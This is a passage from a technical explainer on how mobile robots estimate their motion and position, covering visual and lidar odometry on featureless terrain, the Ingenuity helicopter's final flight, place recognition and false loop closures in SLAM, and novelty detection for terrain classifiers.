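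This is good evidence that a VLM can judge ordinary mountain scenes well enough to guide a robot, but 12.5 kilometres is a short distance. If serious misjudgements happen at random, seeing none over that distance is still compatible with a rate of about one every four kilometres. The hikes also took place in daylight, mostly on established trails, and a person had chosen the general route on a satellite image. Some of the VLM's smaller mistakes may not have led to an intervention because they had no consequences.

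The VLM also ran on OpenAI's servers, which the robot reached over the mobile network. Without a connection, the robot can still walk by the shape of the ground, but it can't read signs or recognise a lake as dangerous. Miki and colleagues tested models on 12 pictures of signs and scored the overlap between the area each model marked as risky and the correct area, where 1 is a perfect match. Open models that might run on board did worse than Gemini 2.0 Flash, which scored 0.91. The mid-sized Gemma 3 27B scored 0.69 and the small Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 0.42. The small models could often read "do not step" but failed to connect the words with the wooden pallet the sign was on.

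## How a robot loses track of its motion on featureless ground

The robot in the Alps stored the risk of a lake or a closed path on a map of the ground around it. Such a map is accurate only if the robot's odometry, its estimate of its own motion, is accurate too. Odometry works only if something in view changes as the robot moves. Smooth sand, fresh snow and the walls of a long tunnel look almost the same as the robot passes them, so it can lose track of its motion.

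### Measuring motion from pictures

Visual odometry compares camera images taken moments apart. The software picks small patches that are easy to find again, such as a pebble and its shadow, and searches for them in the next image. It then calculates the camera movement that best explains how all the patches shifted.

If a helicopter 12 metres above flat ground drifts sideways at 1 metre per second, it moves 3.3 centimetres between images from a downward-facing camera that takes 30 images a second. With a focal length of 300 pixels, every pebble shifts by 300 × 0.033/12 = 0.83 pixels between images. A tilt of only 0.16 degrees would shift the pebbles in the middle of the picture as far, so the software needs gyroscopes to distinguish tilting from drifting. It also needs the height, because the same shift at 24 metres would mean twice the speed.

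Ingenuity, the small helicopter that NASA flew on Mars from 2021 to 2024, worked this way. According to *The Ingenuity Mars Helicopter Specified and Analyzed* (2025), it had inertial sensors, an altimeter that measured height 50 times a second and a downward-looking camera that took 30 images a second. A program called a Kalman filter combined their measurements. It predicted the next position and speed from the last ones, then corrected the prediction with each new measurement, giving more weight to measurements expected to be more accurate. Nobody could steer Ingenuity from Earth, because signals took at least five minutes to arrive.

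How fast drift builds up depends on the kind of error. Random errors of 1 millimetre per image partly cancel, so after a minute (1,800 images) the position is typically off by 1 mm × √1,800, or about 4 centimetres. If the errors are all in the same direction, they add up to 1.8 metres. A heading error of one degree puts the robot 1.7 metres to the side after 100 metres, and the gap grows as it travels further. *Profiling Near-Surface Winds on Mars Using Attitude Data from Mars 2020 Ingenuity* (2024) reports that in field tests of Ingenuity's navigation system on Earth, the estimated angles drifted by about 1.5 degrees after 120 seconds of flight.

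### What sand, snow and ripples do to the tracking

The software can locate a patch more precisely when the patch's brightness changes more sharply. Let S be the sum, over all pixels in the patch, of the squared change in brightness from one pixel to the next along a given direction. The uncertainty in the patch's position along that direction is roughly the camera noise divided by √S.

Suppose a patch is 15 pixels square and the camera noise is 2 brightness levels. Over pebbles, brightness might change by 10 levels per pixel, so S is 225 × 10² = 22,500 and the uncertainty is 0.013 pixels. Over smooth sand, it might change by only 0.2 levels per pixel, so S is 9 and the uncertainty is 0.67 pixels, almost as large as the 0.83-pixel shift the software is trying to measure. Tracking software therefore discards patches with a small S, which on smooth sand may be nearly all of them.

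Fresh snow under a cloudy sky is at least as bad for tracking motion, because it is all one colour and has hardly any shadows on it. The sharpest edge in view may then be the robot's own shadow, which moves with the robot and makes the robot appear to be standing still.

Brightness changes sharply across a ripple's crest and hardly at all along it, so a patch on a straight crest shows movement across the ripples but not parallel to them. Each crest also looks much like the next, so the software may match a patch to the wrong one. It can use the inertial sensors to predict where each patch should appear, though this helps only while the prediction is accurate to within half the distance between crests. Software usually also rejects matches that disagree with the majority, but if most patches have been matched one crest off, this check will reject the correct matches.

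### Ingenuity's last flight

NASA planned five test flights for the Mars helicopter Ingenuity, which ended up making 72. JPL engineers had designed its vision system for flat ground with plenty of pebbles, according to JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024). By January 2024 the helicopter was in a part of Jezero Crater covered with steep sand ripples with few distinct features.

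The slopes were a separate problem. *Structure-Invariant Range-Visual-Inertial Odometry* (2024) notes that the odometry on this mission assumed the terrain was flat. In the example above, a point on a rise 9 metres below the camera shifts a third further than one 12 metres below. Software that places both points at 12 metres will calculate a speed of 1.33 metres per second from the nearer one, when the true speed is 1 metre per second. JPL had updated the software before Flight 34 to correct an error over uneven ground, but these ripples were steep and also had few visual features.

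The first warning came on Flight 70. SpaceNews quotes Travis Brown, Ingenuity's chief engineer, as saying that the navigation system was "starting to struggle" on that flight, though no more than it had on some earlier ones. The second warning was Flight 71, which ended in an emergency landing on 6 January. The helicopter touched down moving sideways at about 2.5 metres per second, five times the speed its designers had allowed for, then bounced and ploughed through the sand. It did not appear to be damaged.

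Flight 72, on 18 January, was meant to be a short vertical hop to check the helicopter's systems and photograph the area so the team could work out where it had landed. The helicopter climbed to 12 metres, hovered, took pictures and began to descend 19 seconds after take-off. At around 20 seconds, the navigation system could no longer find enough features to track. By 32 seconds, the helicopter was on the ground and had stopped transmitting. JPL restored contact the next day, and images that arrived six days after the flight showed severe damage to the rotor blades.

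Without usable images, a filter has to calculate speed from the inertial sensors, and small errors in tilt matter a lot. If the estimated tilt is wrong by half a degree on Mars, where gravity is 3.7 m/s², the filter counts 3.7 × sin 0.5° = 0.03 m/s² of gravity as sideways acceleration. Over the last 12 seconds of the flight, this would add a speed error of 0.4 metres per second, close to the landing limit of about 0.5 metres per second. An error of 2.5 metres per second would need a steady tilt error of about 3 degrees, twice the drift in the two-minute field tests. If Flight 72 landed as fast as Flight 71, wrong matches or the slopes probably added to the error.

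JPL thinks the helicopter most likely hit the side of a ripple while moving sideways at high speed. Håvard Grip, its first pilot, describes what happened next in CBS News' *Lessons learned from Ingenuity Mars helicopter will play into designs*. The body rotated sharply to line up with the slope, which was probably the steepest of any landing, and the stiff rotor had to follow almost instantly. Because the blade tips were moving at nearly 640 km/h, this put enormous bending loads on the blades. All four snapped at their weakest point, about a third of the way from the tip. The damaged rotor then shook so hard that the rest of one blade tore off at the root, and the surge in power demand cut off the radio.

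In early 2024, The Space Review reported that the team presumed a blade had struck the ground. Grip now says that no blade touched it. The matching breaks on all four blades support this, because a strike would probably have damaged them unevenly.

The order of events around the landing is less certain. NASA's *Flight 72 Status Update*, written soon after the flight, said communications ended before touchdown. Grip told the December 2024 briefing that the data were too limited to settle the details, and that fatigue or unseen damage from Flight 71 might have broken the blades just before landing. He was more confident that the root cause was "visually bland terrain, possibly in combination with high local slopes". The evidence for this is good, because the tracking had trouble on three flights in a row over the same kind of ground. JPL has since published the full technical report.

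After Flight 71, the helicopter was already standing among the ripples, so the team could not avoid flying over them. The investigators recommended navigation systems that can handle terrain with few features. *Structure-Invariant Range-Visual-Inertial Odometry* presents a method intended for a larger helicopter that could explore cliffs and craters. The method drops the assumption of flat ground, which should help with slopes, but a camera still needs visible features on the sand to track.

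### Matching one lidar scan to the next

Lidar does not depend on contrast, so many ground robots use it for odometry. The software takes two scans made a moment apart and looks for the movement that lines them up.

In the common "point-to-plane" method, the software first uses the current guess of the robot's motion to place each point of the new scan in the old one. It finds the nearest point there, fits a small flat surface around it, and computes the surface's normal, an arrow of length 1 at right angles to the surface. The mismatch for point i is

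rᵢ = nᵢ · (R pᵢ + t − qᵢ),

where pᵢ is the new point, qᵢ its partner in the old scan, nᵢ the normal, and R and t the rotation and shift to be found. This is the point's distance from the surface, measured at right angles to it. The software chooses R and t to minimise the sum of the squared mismatches, pairs up the points again and repeats until the answer settles.

The method measures only each point's distance from the surface, so a point can slide along a wall without changing the mismatch. In an open field, a scan fits equally well after the robot has moved in any direction across the ground or turned on the spot. In a straight tunnel, it fits equally well anywhere along the length. Engineers call this degeneracy, meaning that the data lack information about motion in some direction.

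### How noise turns into false confidence

If the robot shifts by a small distance along direction x, each mismatch changes by that distance times nₓ, the x-component of the normal. The information about x is therefore the sum of nₓ² over all points. If the distance measurements have an error of σ, the uncertainty in x is σ/√(Σnₓ²).

Suppose a robot is driving along a smooth, round tunnel in direction x. Its scan has 990 points on the walls and 10 on a flat rock face directly facing it. The wall normals point across the tunnel, so their x-component, nₓ, is zero, while the 10 points on the rock each contribute 1 to the sum of nₓ². With a range error of 2 centimetres, those 10 points are enough to reduce the uncertainty along the tunnel to 2/√10, or about 0.6 centimetres.

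Once the robot passes the rock, only the walls remain, and the scan contains no information about x, the distance the robot has moved along the tunnel. The calculated information about x should therefore be zero and the uncertainty infinite. But the software calculates the normals from noisy points, so each one leans slightly forwards or backwards. If the typical error in nₓ is 0.02, the 990 points contribute 990 × 0.02² ≈ 0.4 to the calculated information, and the software calculates an uncertainty of 2/√0.4, or about 3 centimetres.

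The position can be wrong by far more than that, because the solver stays close to its starting guess where the walls provide no information. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Degenerate in Whose Frame?*, aligned 365 pairs of scans from three tunnels and a corridor, starting each time from the guess that the robot had not moved. Between scans about a second apart, the robot had moved a median of 85 centimetres, but the alignment gave only 3 centimetres.

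A lidar reading that wrongly shows no motion can outweigh an accurate reading from another sensor if its stated uncertainty is too small. Suppose the wheels measure 85 centimetres of travel in one step, with an uncertainty of 5, and the lidar alignment gives 0, with a falsely low uncertainty of 3.2. Weighting each by the inverse of its squared uncertainty gives a combined estimate of about 25 centimetres, with a stated uncertainty of less than 3. After 100 such steps, the robot has driven 85 metres, but its map shows about 25. Any computed bound on the position error, such as a protection level, would also be much too small if it relied on these figures.

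Cao, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *SA-LIVO* that weak information is harmless because the filter falls back on its other sensors, but wrong information with high confidence overrides them. They find the same problem with cameras. If 100 tracked points have independent errors of one pixel, their average is accurate to a tenth of a pixel. If all 100 share the same one-pixel error because the whole frame is blurred, the average is still off by a full pixel, and software that assumes the errors are independent overstates its accuracy tenfold. Their system limits how much weight the camera can have in each direction. It was the most accurate, or tied for most accurate, on 22 of 24 test recordings.

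### Detecting the direction with no information

The standard test for degeneracy extends the sum of nₓ² to every possible motion. A rigid body can shift in three directions and turn about three axes, so the information forms a 6 × 6 matrix. Its eigenvectors are six independent motions, and each has an eigenvalue that measures how much information the scan contains about it. If an eigenvalue falls below a threshold, the software treats that motion as degenerate. In the tunnel example, the eigenvalue is about 495 for sliding sideways and 0.4 for sliding along the tunnel, so a threshold of 1 would mark sliding along the tunnel as degenerate.

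That threshold would soon fail on other scans. If the normals were off by 0.05 instead of 0.02, the false total would be 2.5. With the error still at 0.02, a scan with 100 times as many points would raise the total from 0.4 to 40. The units also matter, because the entries for rotation involve squared distances. Switching from metres to centimetres multiplies them by 10,000 relative to the entries for shifts, which can make a different motion appear weakest.

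Even the choice of origin affects the result. In a perfectly round tunnel, spinning about the tunnel's axis also leaves every mismatch unchanged. This spin is a pure rotation if the software measures motion from a point on the axis, but a rotation plus a sideways shift if it measures from a point one metre to the side. Zhang and colleagues show that a detector that reports on the six basic motions separately will therefore flag different motions depending on the origin, even without noise.

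In the study's recordings, moving the origin by half a metre changed the standard test's yes-or-no result in only 1 per cent of cases, but it changed the position correction by more than a millimetre in 69.5 per cent. The median difference was 4 millimetres, which hardly matters, but the largest was 87 centimetres. The study measured single steps, so it does not show how these differences would build up over a whole drive.

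Zhang and colleagues propose dividing the information about a motion by the total squared distance that the motion would move all the points. This gives a fraction between 0 and 1 that does not depend on the origin or the units. For sliding along the tunnel it is 0.4/990, or 0.0004, far below their threshold of 0.01. For sliding sideways it is 0.5. A hundred times as many points would leave both figures unchanged. The 10 points on the rock face would raise the figure for sliding along the tunnel to 0.0104, just above the threshold. In simulated corridors with nine combinations of noise and point spacing, this was the only measure tested that always gave the right number of degenerate motions with a single threshold.

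Hulchuk, Bayer and Faigl (2026), in *LiLi*, also object that the eigenvalue test keeps the pairs of matching points fixed, although in practice the software pairs the points again whenever the estimate moves. Their method finds the best alignment, pushes the scan slightly away from it and runs the alignment again. If the scan returns to where it was, the surroundings hold it in place. If it settles somewhere else, the difference between the two positions gives the degenerate motion. On a simulated flat surface without noise, both methods had an error of 0.033 units. With noise, the error rose to 0.251 for the eigenvalue test and 0.057 for the new method. The new method takes more computing time, and Hulchuk and colleagues warn that it may find degeneracy where there is none if the surroundings are highly repetitive.

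### Letting another sensor fill the gap

Once the software has found the degenerate direction, it can keep the lidar's correction in every other direction and use another sensor for that one. In the tunnel example, the lidar would still fix the robot's sideways position to within a millimetre, and the wheels would supply the figure of 85 centimetres along the tunnel.

Hulchuk and colleagues tested this with a wheeled robot in a curved tunnel 260 metres long, using a surveying instrument to track its true position. Without handling of degeneracy, the lidar odometry failed as soon as the robot entered. Other versions filled the gap with wheel odometry, using either the eigenvalue test or the new method to choose the direction. On a single pass, the average position error was 0.37 metres with the eigenvalue test and 0.29 metres with the new method. On a 430-metre round trip, the version with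 the eigenvalue test lost its position at the cluttered tunnel entrance and corrupted its map, which made further degeneracy harder to detect. The new method finished the trip with an error of 0.54 metres.

The single pass shows only a modest advantage, and one failure in one tunnel is too little evidence to judge how often the eigenvalue test fails. The evidence is stronger that the robot needed some such method to get through the tunnel at all. Its success also depended on its wheels gripping the ground. On the wet mud described earlier, where a robot might cover only a third of the commanded distance, the wheel measurements would be wrong in exactly the direction that the lidar could not check.

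A flying or handheld device has no wheels to measure its motion, so a camera has to supply the missing measurement. For *DGV-DLIVO*, Zhang (2026) pushed a cart with a lidar, a camera and inertial sensors along 40 metres of a spillway tunnel at a hydropower plant. The walls had little texture, repeated patterns and uneven light. The software first finds the direction in which the lidar cannot measure motion, then searches the image for stains, joints and other marks whose brightness changes along that direction. It removes the lidar's false information in that direction and uses the camera to correct the motion estimate only there. Zhang also ran five existing systems on the same recording.

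| System | Sensors besides inertial | Error after 40 m |
|---|---|---|
| DGV-DLIVO | Lidar and camera | 3.46 m |
| VINS-Mono | Camera | 10.29 m |
| R3LIVE | Lidar and camera | 16.61 m |
| FAST-LIO2 | Lidar | 36.01 m |
| DLIO | Lidar | 38.82 m |
| FAST-LIVO2 | Lidar and camera | 39.96 m |

The position estimates from the two systems without a camera barely moved from the start, which is consistent with the tunnel calculation. FAST-LIVO2 has a camera, but its estimate still only oscillated around the starting point. It looks for visual cues near lidar points, and in this tunnel many of those points fell on blank wall. VINS-Mono's error along the tunnel was fairly small, but its estimated path curved sharply to one side.

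DGV-DLIVO was clearly the best of the six, but its error was 3.46 metres over 40 metres, or almost 9 per cent. The reference measurements were also rough, because Zhang noted by hand when the cart passed markers placed every two metres. A second, handheld test covered only about 6 metres. In a dark pipe, the images had too little contrast for the camera to measure motion in the direction the lidar missed.

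Even when a second sensor helps, its errors add up. If the wheels overestimate distance by 2 per cent, the robot's position estimate will be 20 metres out after a kilometre of tunnel, however well the software handles the lidar data. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Degeneracy-Orthogonal Geometric Constraints for LiDAR SLAM*, point out that rejecting bad corrections keeps the estimate stable but does not supply the missing information about motion. To remove accumulated drift, their system looks for pipe joints and structural rings that the robot passed on the way in. It has to tell them apart by small differences in the surface, because the rings in a tunnel look almost identical.

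## How a robot mistakes one place for another

The tunnel robot can cancel its drift only if it recognises a ring it passed earlier. It does this by matching its current view to a stored view of the same place, which engineers call place recognition. A correct match can remove an error that has built up over kilometres, but a wrong one can ruin a previously accurate map.

### From an image to a position

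A neural network first turns the camera image into a descriptor, a list of numbers that summarises the whole view. *QdaVPR* (Wan, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses 4,096 numbers. The software scales every descriptor to length 1, then compares two of them by multiplying their corresponding numbers and adding the results. The sum, called the cosine similarity, is 1 for identical descriptors and lower for less similar ones. If descriptors had only two numbers, for example, a current view of (0.8, 0.6) would have a similarity of 0.96 with a stored view of (0.6, 0.8) and 0.80 with one of (1, 0), so the software would pick (0.6, 0.8).

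The software often follows with a geometric check. It pairs up features in the two images, as in visual odometry, and counts how many pairs fit a single change of viewpoint. Two pictures of the same rock usually give many more such pairs than pictures of two different rocks.

The software then works out where the robot is relative to the stored view. If that view belongs to a prior map, this gives a position fix. If the robot recorded the view earlier on the same trip, this gives a loop closure, a link in the map between the robot's present position and an earlier one.

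### One place with two appearances

A clearing that was green in June may be white in January and nearly black at dusk, and the descriptor computed from its image changes too. Researchers measure how well a system recognizes places despite such changes using Recall@1, the share of images for which the most similar stored image shows the right place.

Recent scores are high. Wan and colleagues report a score of 93.5 per cent for matching winter images to summer ones on Nordland, a set of 27,592 views per season from the front of a train. A match counts as correct if it is within ten frames of the right one. Their system scored 97.5 per cent on Tokyo 24/7, which compares phone pictures taken day and night with daytime street images, and 97.8 per cent on the night images of SVOX, from Oxford.

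These tests are easier than recognising places in a forest, because the train's camera always looks the same way from the same rails and the cities have buildings. On *WildCross* (2026), a set of repeated recordings of routes through natural terrain, the best method reached 64 per cent within a recording and 61 per cent between recordings, even after extra training on such images. The same method exceeds 90 per cent on established city tests.

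Places were especially hard to recognise when the route was travelled in reverse. In *Beyond Appearance*, Matheson, McShanag and colleagues (2026) tested MegaLoc, a leading place-recognition system, on two of the WildCross forests. In the first, it recognised 87.5 per cent of places in a repeat recording made 14 months later, but only 38.0 per cent in one that followed the route mostly in reverse. In the second forest, the figures were 72.9 and 15.4 per cent. Recognising places is therefore harder for a robot retracing its steps to get home than for one repeating last year's route.

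A robot visiting a place for the first time may have only overhead images to match against its own view. *M3GA-Wild* (2026) compares ground views with aerial images of forests, and the best method without extra training scored 1.41 per cent. Extra training helped little, because the canopy hides most of the landmarks.

### Ignoring the light without ignoring the place

Engineers train the network to give similar descriptors to pictures of the same place taken under different conditions. Wan and colleagues alter the training images to simulate fog, rain, snow, wind, night and sun. A second, smaller network predicts the condition from the main network's features, and training adjusts the main network to make those predictions less accurate, which removes cues to the weather and time of day from its features.

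Some of those cues may also help to identify the place. Suppose a descriptor contains only brightness and the density of tree trunks. An open clearing scores (0.9, 0.3) by day and (0.2, 0.3) at night, while a shaded hollow scores (0.4, 0.3) by day. A network that ignores brightness will recognise the clearing at night, but it cannot distinguish the clearing from the hollow. Wan and colleagues therefore add another training term that pushes the descriptors of different places apart.

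So far, there is better evidence that conditions such as lighting affect current systems too much than too little. Suppose a robot maps a forest over a long day and returns at dusk to a clearing it first saw at noon. Its map contains the noon view of the clearing and dusk views of other places. As *What makes visual place recognition easy or hard?* (2021) points out, different places in the same condition tend to look more alike than one place in different conditions, so the software may match the clearing to a dusk view of somewhere else.

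Kim, Jung and Kim (2026), in *What Should Visual Place Recognition Be Invariant To?*, measured this effect with eleven systems and six datasets. For the Nordland dataset, they matched summer images to a winter database, then added summer images of other places as distractors. Some distractors came from just outside the ten-frame limit and partly showed the same scene, so the researchers also ran the test without distractors from within 1,000 frames.

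| System | Recall@1, winter images only | With summer distractors | With distant summer distractors only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALAD-CM | 96.0% | 87.7% | 91.1% |
| SelaVPR++ | 96.0% | 70.4% | 80.4% |
| MegaLoc | 92.9% | 73.1% | 79.5% |
| BoQ | 88.5% | 44.4% | 54.4% |

SALAD-CM and SelaVPR++ tie on the ordinary test but differ by 17 points on the test with the distractors. An ordinary Recall@1 score therefore poorly predicts how a system will perform with a map recorded in mixed conditions.

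Removing information about conditions, such as day or night, from a trained system's descriptors often helped. One method, INLP, finds the directions in descriptor space that distinguish two conditions and deletes them. On day and night images from Oxford, with distant distractors, INLP raised the score of an older system, AnyLoc, from 20.7 to 89.5 per cent.

The paper has only weak evidence that such methods erase details of the place. A cruder method, which rescales the descriptors from each condition to a common average and spread, cut MegaLoc's score on a small day-night set from 90.6 to 63.3 per cent. Lost detail could explain the drop, but the average and spread were estimated from only about 20 images per condition, so poor estimates are at least as likely a cause.

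### Two places with one appearance

The opposite error, perceptual aliasing, occurs when two places look alike to the robot's sensors. On the 14-month repeat, MegaLoc matched 34 of 271 images to the wrong place. Matheson and colleagues attribute most of these errors to trails with similar framing, or to glare and viewpoint changes that made the right image look less similar.

Written descriptions of the scene did not help. The researchers had vision-language models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, describe each image, then matched the descriptions. The best combination found the right place 22.1 per cent of the time, against 87.5 per cent for MegaLoc's descriptors. Descriptions of the same place were at most 1.09 times as similar as descriptions of different places. A description such as "a narrow trail between tall trees" may be accurate for one place, but it also fits much of the forest.

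### What one false loop closure does to a map

SLAM software commonly stores the robot's path as a pose graph. Each node is a position and heading, and each link is a measured movement between two nodes. Odometry links join consecutive nodes, and loop closures join nodes that appear to be at the same place. The measurements never agree exactly, so an optimiser looks for the path that minimises

Σ (eᵢ/σᵢ)²,

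where eᵢ is the mismatch between link i and the path, and σᵢ is the link's expected error.

Suppose a robot drives straight along a forest trail from one clearing to another 100 metres away, adding a node to its map every metre. Each odometry link between nodes has an expected error of 1 degree in heading and 5 centimetres in distance. The clearings look alike, so the software adds a loop closure that puts the second clearing on top of the first, with an expected error of 10 centimetres.

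If the path stays straight, the false link between the two clearings is off by 1,000 times its expected error and adds a million to the sum of squared errors. The optimiser can avoid this by turning the path 3.6 degrees at each of its 100 steps, which bends the straight trail into a ring 32 metres across. Each step is then off by 3.6 times its expected error, but the sum is only 100 × 3.6², or about 1,300. Everything the robot maps afterwards is also misplaced, so a ravine 20 metres beyond the second clearing appears on the map 20 metres beyond the first.

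Instead of finding the ring, an optimiser that starts from a straight path could shrink every step to about 4 centimetres, leaving the clearings 4 metres apart. *TACO* (Olivastri, Pretto and Fischer, 2026) describes paths that collapse almost to a point and others that spread far beyond their true extent. When several robots share a map, a single false loop closure can corrupt the positions of all of them (*An Addendum to NeBula*, 2025).

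### Asking for more than one match

The simplest defence is a strict threshold on similarity, but this also rejects some correct matches. Matheson and colleagues measured how many remain using recall at 100 per cent precision, the share of images a system can still match when the threshold is just strict enough to exclude every false match. For MegaLoc on the 14-month repeat, this was 50.9 per cent in the first forest and 10.2 per cent in the second. A robot would do worse in practice, because it has to choose the threshold without knowing which matches are false.

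Requiring several matches in a row works better. The software compares the last five images with five stored images along a route, allowing for different speeds and directions, and averages the similarities. A chance resemblance seldom lasts for five images, so recall at 100 per cent precision rose to 71.6 per cent in the first forest and 62.4 per cent in the second. Recall stayed at 0.4 per cent on the reverse route through the second forest, because views in opposite directions have too little in common.

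Averaging the descriptors instead of the similarities gave almost as good a Recall@1 in the first forest, at 91.5 per cent against 94.1, but recall at 100 per cent precision fell to 36.5 per cent. Averaging descriptors blurs the differences between similar places, which makes it harder to find a threshold that excludes every false match.

Software can also check a proposed loop closure against the odometry. *DARE-SLAM* (2021) uses the fact that the movements around a true loop must cancel out, apart from measurement error. In the example, the odometry shows 100 metres of travel in a straight line, with an expected distance error of only half a metre, so the false link would fail this check.

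The check becomes weaker on longer routes. If the clearings were 500 metres apart, the path could close into a ring by turning only 0.72 degrees at each step, which is less than the expected error of any single link. Olivastri and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in the first stage of their method, which tests each new loop closure as it arrives. A second stage later re-examines the links that the first accepted.

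### Letting the optimiser reject a link

Some false loop closures will pass these checks, so the optimiser must also be able to ignore them. One approach limits how much any one loop closure can add to the sum. With a limit of 9, keeping the trail straight adds 9 and bending it into a ring adds 1,300, so the trail stays straight. A related method, switchable constraints, gives each loop closure a weight between 0 and 1. The optimiser can lower this weight, but doing so adds a penalty to the sum.

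Olivastri and colleagues tested such methods by adding false links to real maps. They counted a run as successful if the typical position error was below 0.75 metres. When half the links were false, switchable constraints succeeded in 95 per cent of runs on two-dimensional maps, and the researchers' own method, TACO, succeeded in 90 per cent. TACO took 46 milliseconds to process each new link, compared with 3.6 seconds for switchable constraints. When 90 per cent of the links were false, switchable constraints succeeded in 87 per cent of runs and TACO in 53 per cent.

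These false links joined randomly chosen positions, so they rarely agreed with one another, whereas the false links a robot makes in practice often do. Lajoie, Hu and colleagues (2018) point out in *Modeling Perceptual Aliasing in SLAM via Discrete-Continuous Graphical Models* that a robot records many images of each place, so two places that look alike produce many false links that all support the same wrong map.

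Suppose the robot stays in the second clearing longer and 200 of its images match the first. With the limit of 9, rejecting all 200 links adds a penalty of 1,800, while the penalty for the ring is still about 1,300, so the optimiser now produces the ring. Methods that look for the largest set of links that are consistent with each other have the same weakness, because the 200 false links may be the largest such set. Requiring five matches in a row doesn't help either if the trails leading into the two clearings also look alike.

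Lajoie and colleagues treat such links as related. Their optimiser incurs a penalty for accepting one link and rejecting a related one, so it tends to accept or reject them together. It recovered correct maps even when half the loop closures were false and closely related, but their implementation was slow. *Change-Robust Online Topological Memory for Long-Term Relocalization and Semantic Navigation* (2026) postpones the decision by keeping several possible paths and merging two only after accepting a loop closure between them.

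*Who Went Where When on the Lunar Surface* (2026) is more optimistic. It calls the two main families of robust methods "very effective" against perceptual aliasing, though insufficient when a robot in the team sends deliberately misleading data. This assessment is fair when true links outnumber false ones and the false ones are scattered. A long stretch of uniform forest can violate both conditions even without deliberately misleading data.

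### Measuring confidence in a match

A high similarity is weak evidence of a correct match if many other places score almost as high. A common measure of confidence therefore compares the best match with the next best. If their similarities are 0.80 and 0.78, the ratio of the second to the first is 0.98 and the match is doubtful. If they are 0.80 and 0.48, the ratio is 0.60 and the best match stands out.

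*Through the Lens of Doubt* (Miller, Milford and colleagues, 2025) extended this idea to the ten best matches. Its first measure divides each of the other nine similarities by the best one and averages the results. The second divides the median of all ten by the best. A third, SU, averages these two measures. None requires training.

The researchers tested the measures with nine place-recognition systems on six datasets. They scored each measure by the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 means the measure ranks every correct match above every wrong one. SU averaged 0.92, compared with 0.88 for the simple ratio and 0.83 for the distance between descriptors. A geometric check using learned features scored 0.95 but took 84 milliseconds per image, while SU took 0.03.

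SU's advantage came mostly from the weaker systems. With SALAD, one of the strongest, SU and the simple ratio both scored 0.97. Miller and colleagues warn that their measures may do worse in extremely repetitive scenes. Densely spaced stored images could make a good match look ambiguous, because the ten best matches may all show the right place from slightly different positions.

Yanko and Shavit (2026), in *KappaPlace*, trained a network to estimate the reliability of each image. It produces a number κ, which is high when the image's descriptor should lie close to the typical descriptor for its place and low when the view is ambiguous. For two images with reliabilities κ₁ and κ₂ and similarity s, the confidence in the match is

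√(κ₁² + κ₂² + 2κ₁κ₂s).

Similarity counts for more between two clear images than between two vague ones. For example, at a similarity of 0.8, two clear images (κ = 10) give a confidence of 19.0, and two vague ones (κ = 2) give 3.8.

To test this, the researchers sorted images into groups by confidence and compared each group's Recall@1 with an expected value, which ranged from 1 for the most confident group to 0 for the least. On MSLS, a set of street images from many cities, the average gap was 0.074 with KappaPlace, 0.209 with an earlier method called SUE and 0.380 with descriptor distance. KappaPlace did worse than descriptor distance on AmsterTime, which pairs historical and modern photographs (0.310 against 0.209), and slightly worse than SUE on Pittsburgh street images. Yanko and Shavit acknowledge that the score depends on how the images are grouped.

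### When the right answer is "none of these"

A search for the nearest stored descriptor always finds one, even if the robot has never been near any of the stored places. In wholly new terrain, every match is false, so the software should add no link and continue on odometry alone. Accepting a false match can make separate places overlap on the map, which is a worse error than the drift left by rejecting a true match.

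Standard tests barely measure how often a robot mistakes a new place for one it has already visited. Kim and colleagues, for example, excluded images that had no correct match in the database, but a robot exploring new ground records mostly such images. If its software wrongly matches 1 per cent of them to earlier places, 1,000 such images produce ten false loop closures.

Some defences also assume that the robot has visited the place before. Olivastri and colleagues assume that most loop closures are true, but if the robot has not returned to any earlier place, all of them are false. The gap between the best and next-best match can also mislead. If a new clearing resembles exactly one stored clearing, the gap is large and the robot mistakes one for the other with high confidence.

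KappaPlace comes closer to a "none of these" answer. For a view of mostly foliage, it gave low confidence to its three best candidates. But its formula depends more on how clear the two images are than on how similar they are. Two clear images (κ = 10 for each) with a similarity of 0.2 get a confidence of 15.5, while two vague ones (κ = 2 for each) get at most 4. A sharp picture of a place the robot has never visited could therefore score higher than a blurred picture of one it has.

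## Detecting that the input is unfamiliar

Like place-recognition software, a terrain classifier has no "none of these" option. Engineers therefore add a novelty detector, a program that scores how much an input differs from the training data and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

### Uncertainty from noise and from lack of data

Suppose a robot has crossed 100 patches of gravel and measured an average traction of 0.7, with single patches typically 0.1 above or below that. The average is then accurate to about 0.1/√100 = 0.01, and after 10,000 crossings it would be accurate to 0.001. The next patch would still differ from the average by about 0.1. More data doesn't reduce this variation between patches, which statisticians call aleatoric uncertainty.

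Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data. After only four crossings, the average for gravel would be accurate to 0.05, and the robot may have no measurements for wet mud. *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (2017) reports that more training data reduced epistemic uncertainty but left aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise, about the same. When the test images came from a different dataset, only epistemic uncertainty rose. A detector that measures only noise will therefore miss new terrain.

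A planner also has to treat noise and epistemic uncertainty differently. *Learning-Based Complex Terrain Navigation Under Uncertainty* (Cai, 2025) handles noise by planning for the average of the worst outcomes, much as X-Racer does. Ground with high epistemic uncertainty has no reliable outcomes to average, so Cai adds a separate penalty for driving there.

### Confidence, disagreement and distance

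The simplest detectors check the image before any network processes it. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, measure an image's brightness, colour saturation, disorder and amount of edges. They flag the image if any of the four is more extreme than in about 99 per cent of the training images. This could catch a frame washed out by glare, but it would miss a wire fence in normal light.

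Another method that also takes little computation uses the classifier's highest softmax probability as a measure of confidence, and flags the input as unfamiliar when that probability falls below a threshold such as 0.7. This method would miss the fence in the earlier example too, because the classifier gave it a 98 per cent probability of being vegetation.

Engineers can also train several networks on the same data from different random starting points and measure how much their predictions differ. In the earlier wet-mud example, the training data were all dry, so training never changed w, the number representing the effect of wetness. If five copies start with w spread between −0.2 and 0.2, they all predict 0.95 for dry dirt, but their predictions for wet mud range from 0.75 to 1.15. An alarm that goes off when predictions differ by more than 0.1 would detect the mud. If all five start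 at w = 0, they all wrongly predict 0.95 for the mud too, and the alarm doesn't go off. Real networks can fail in the same way when they all learn the same shortcut.

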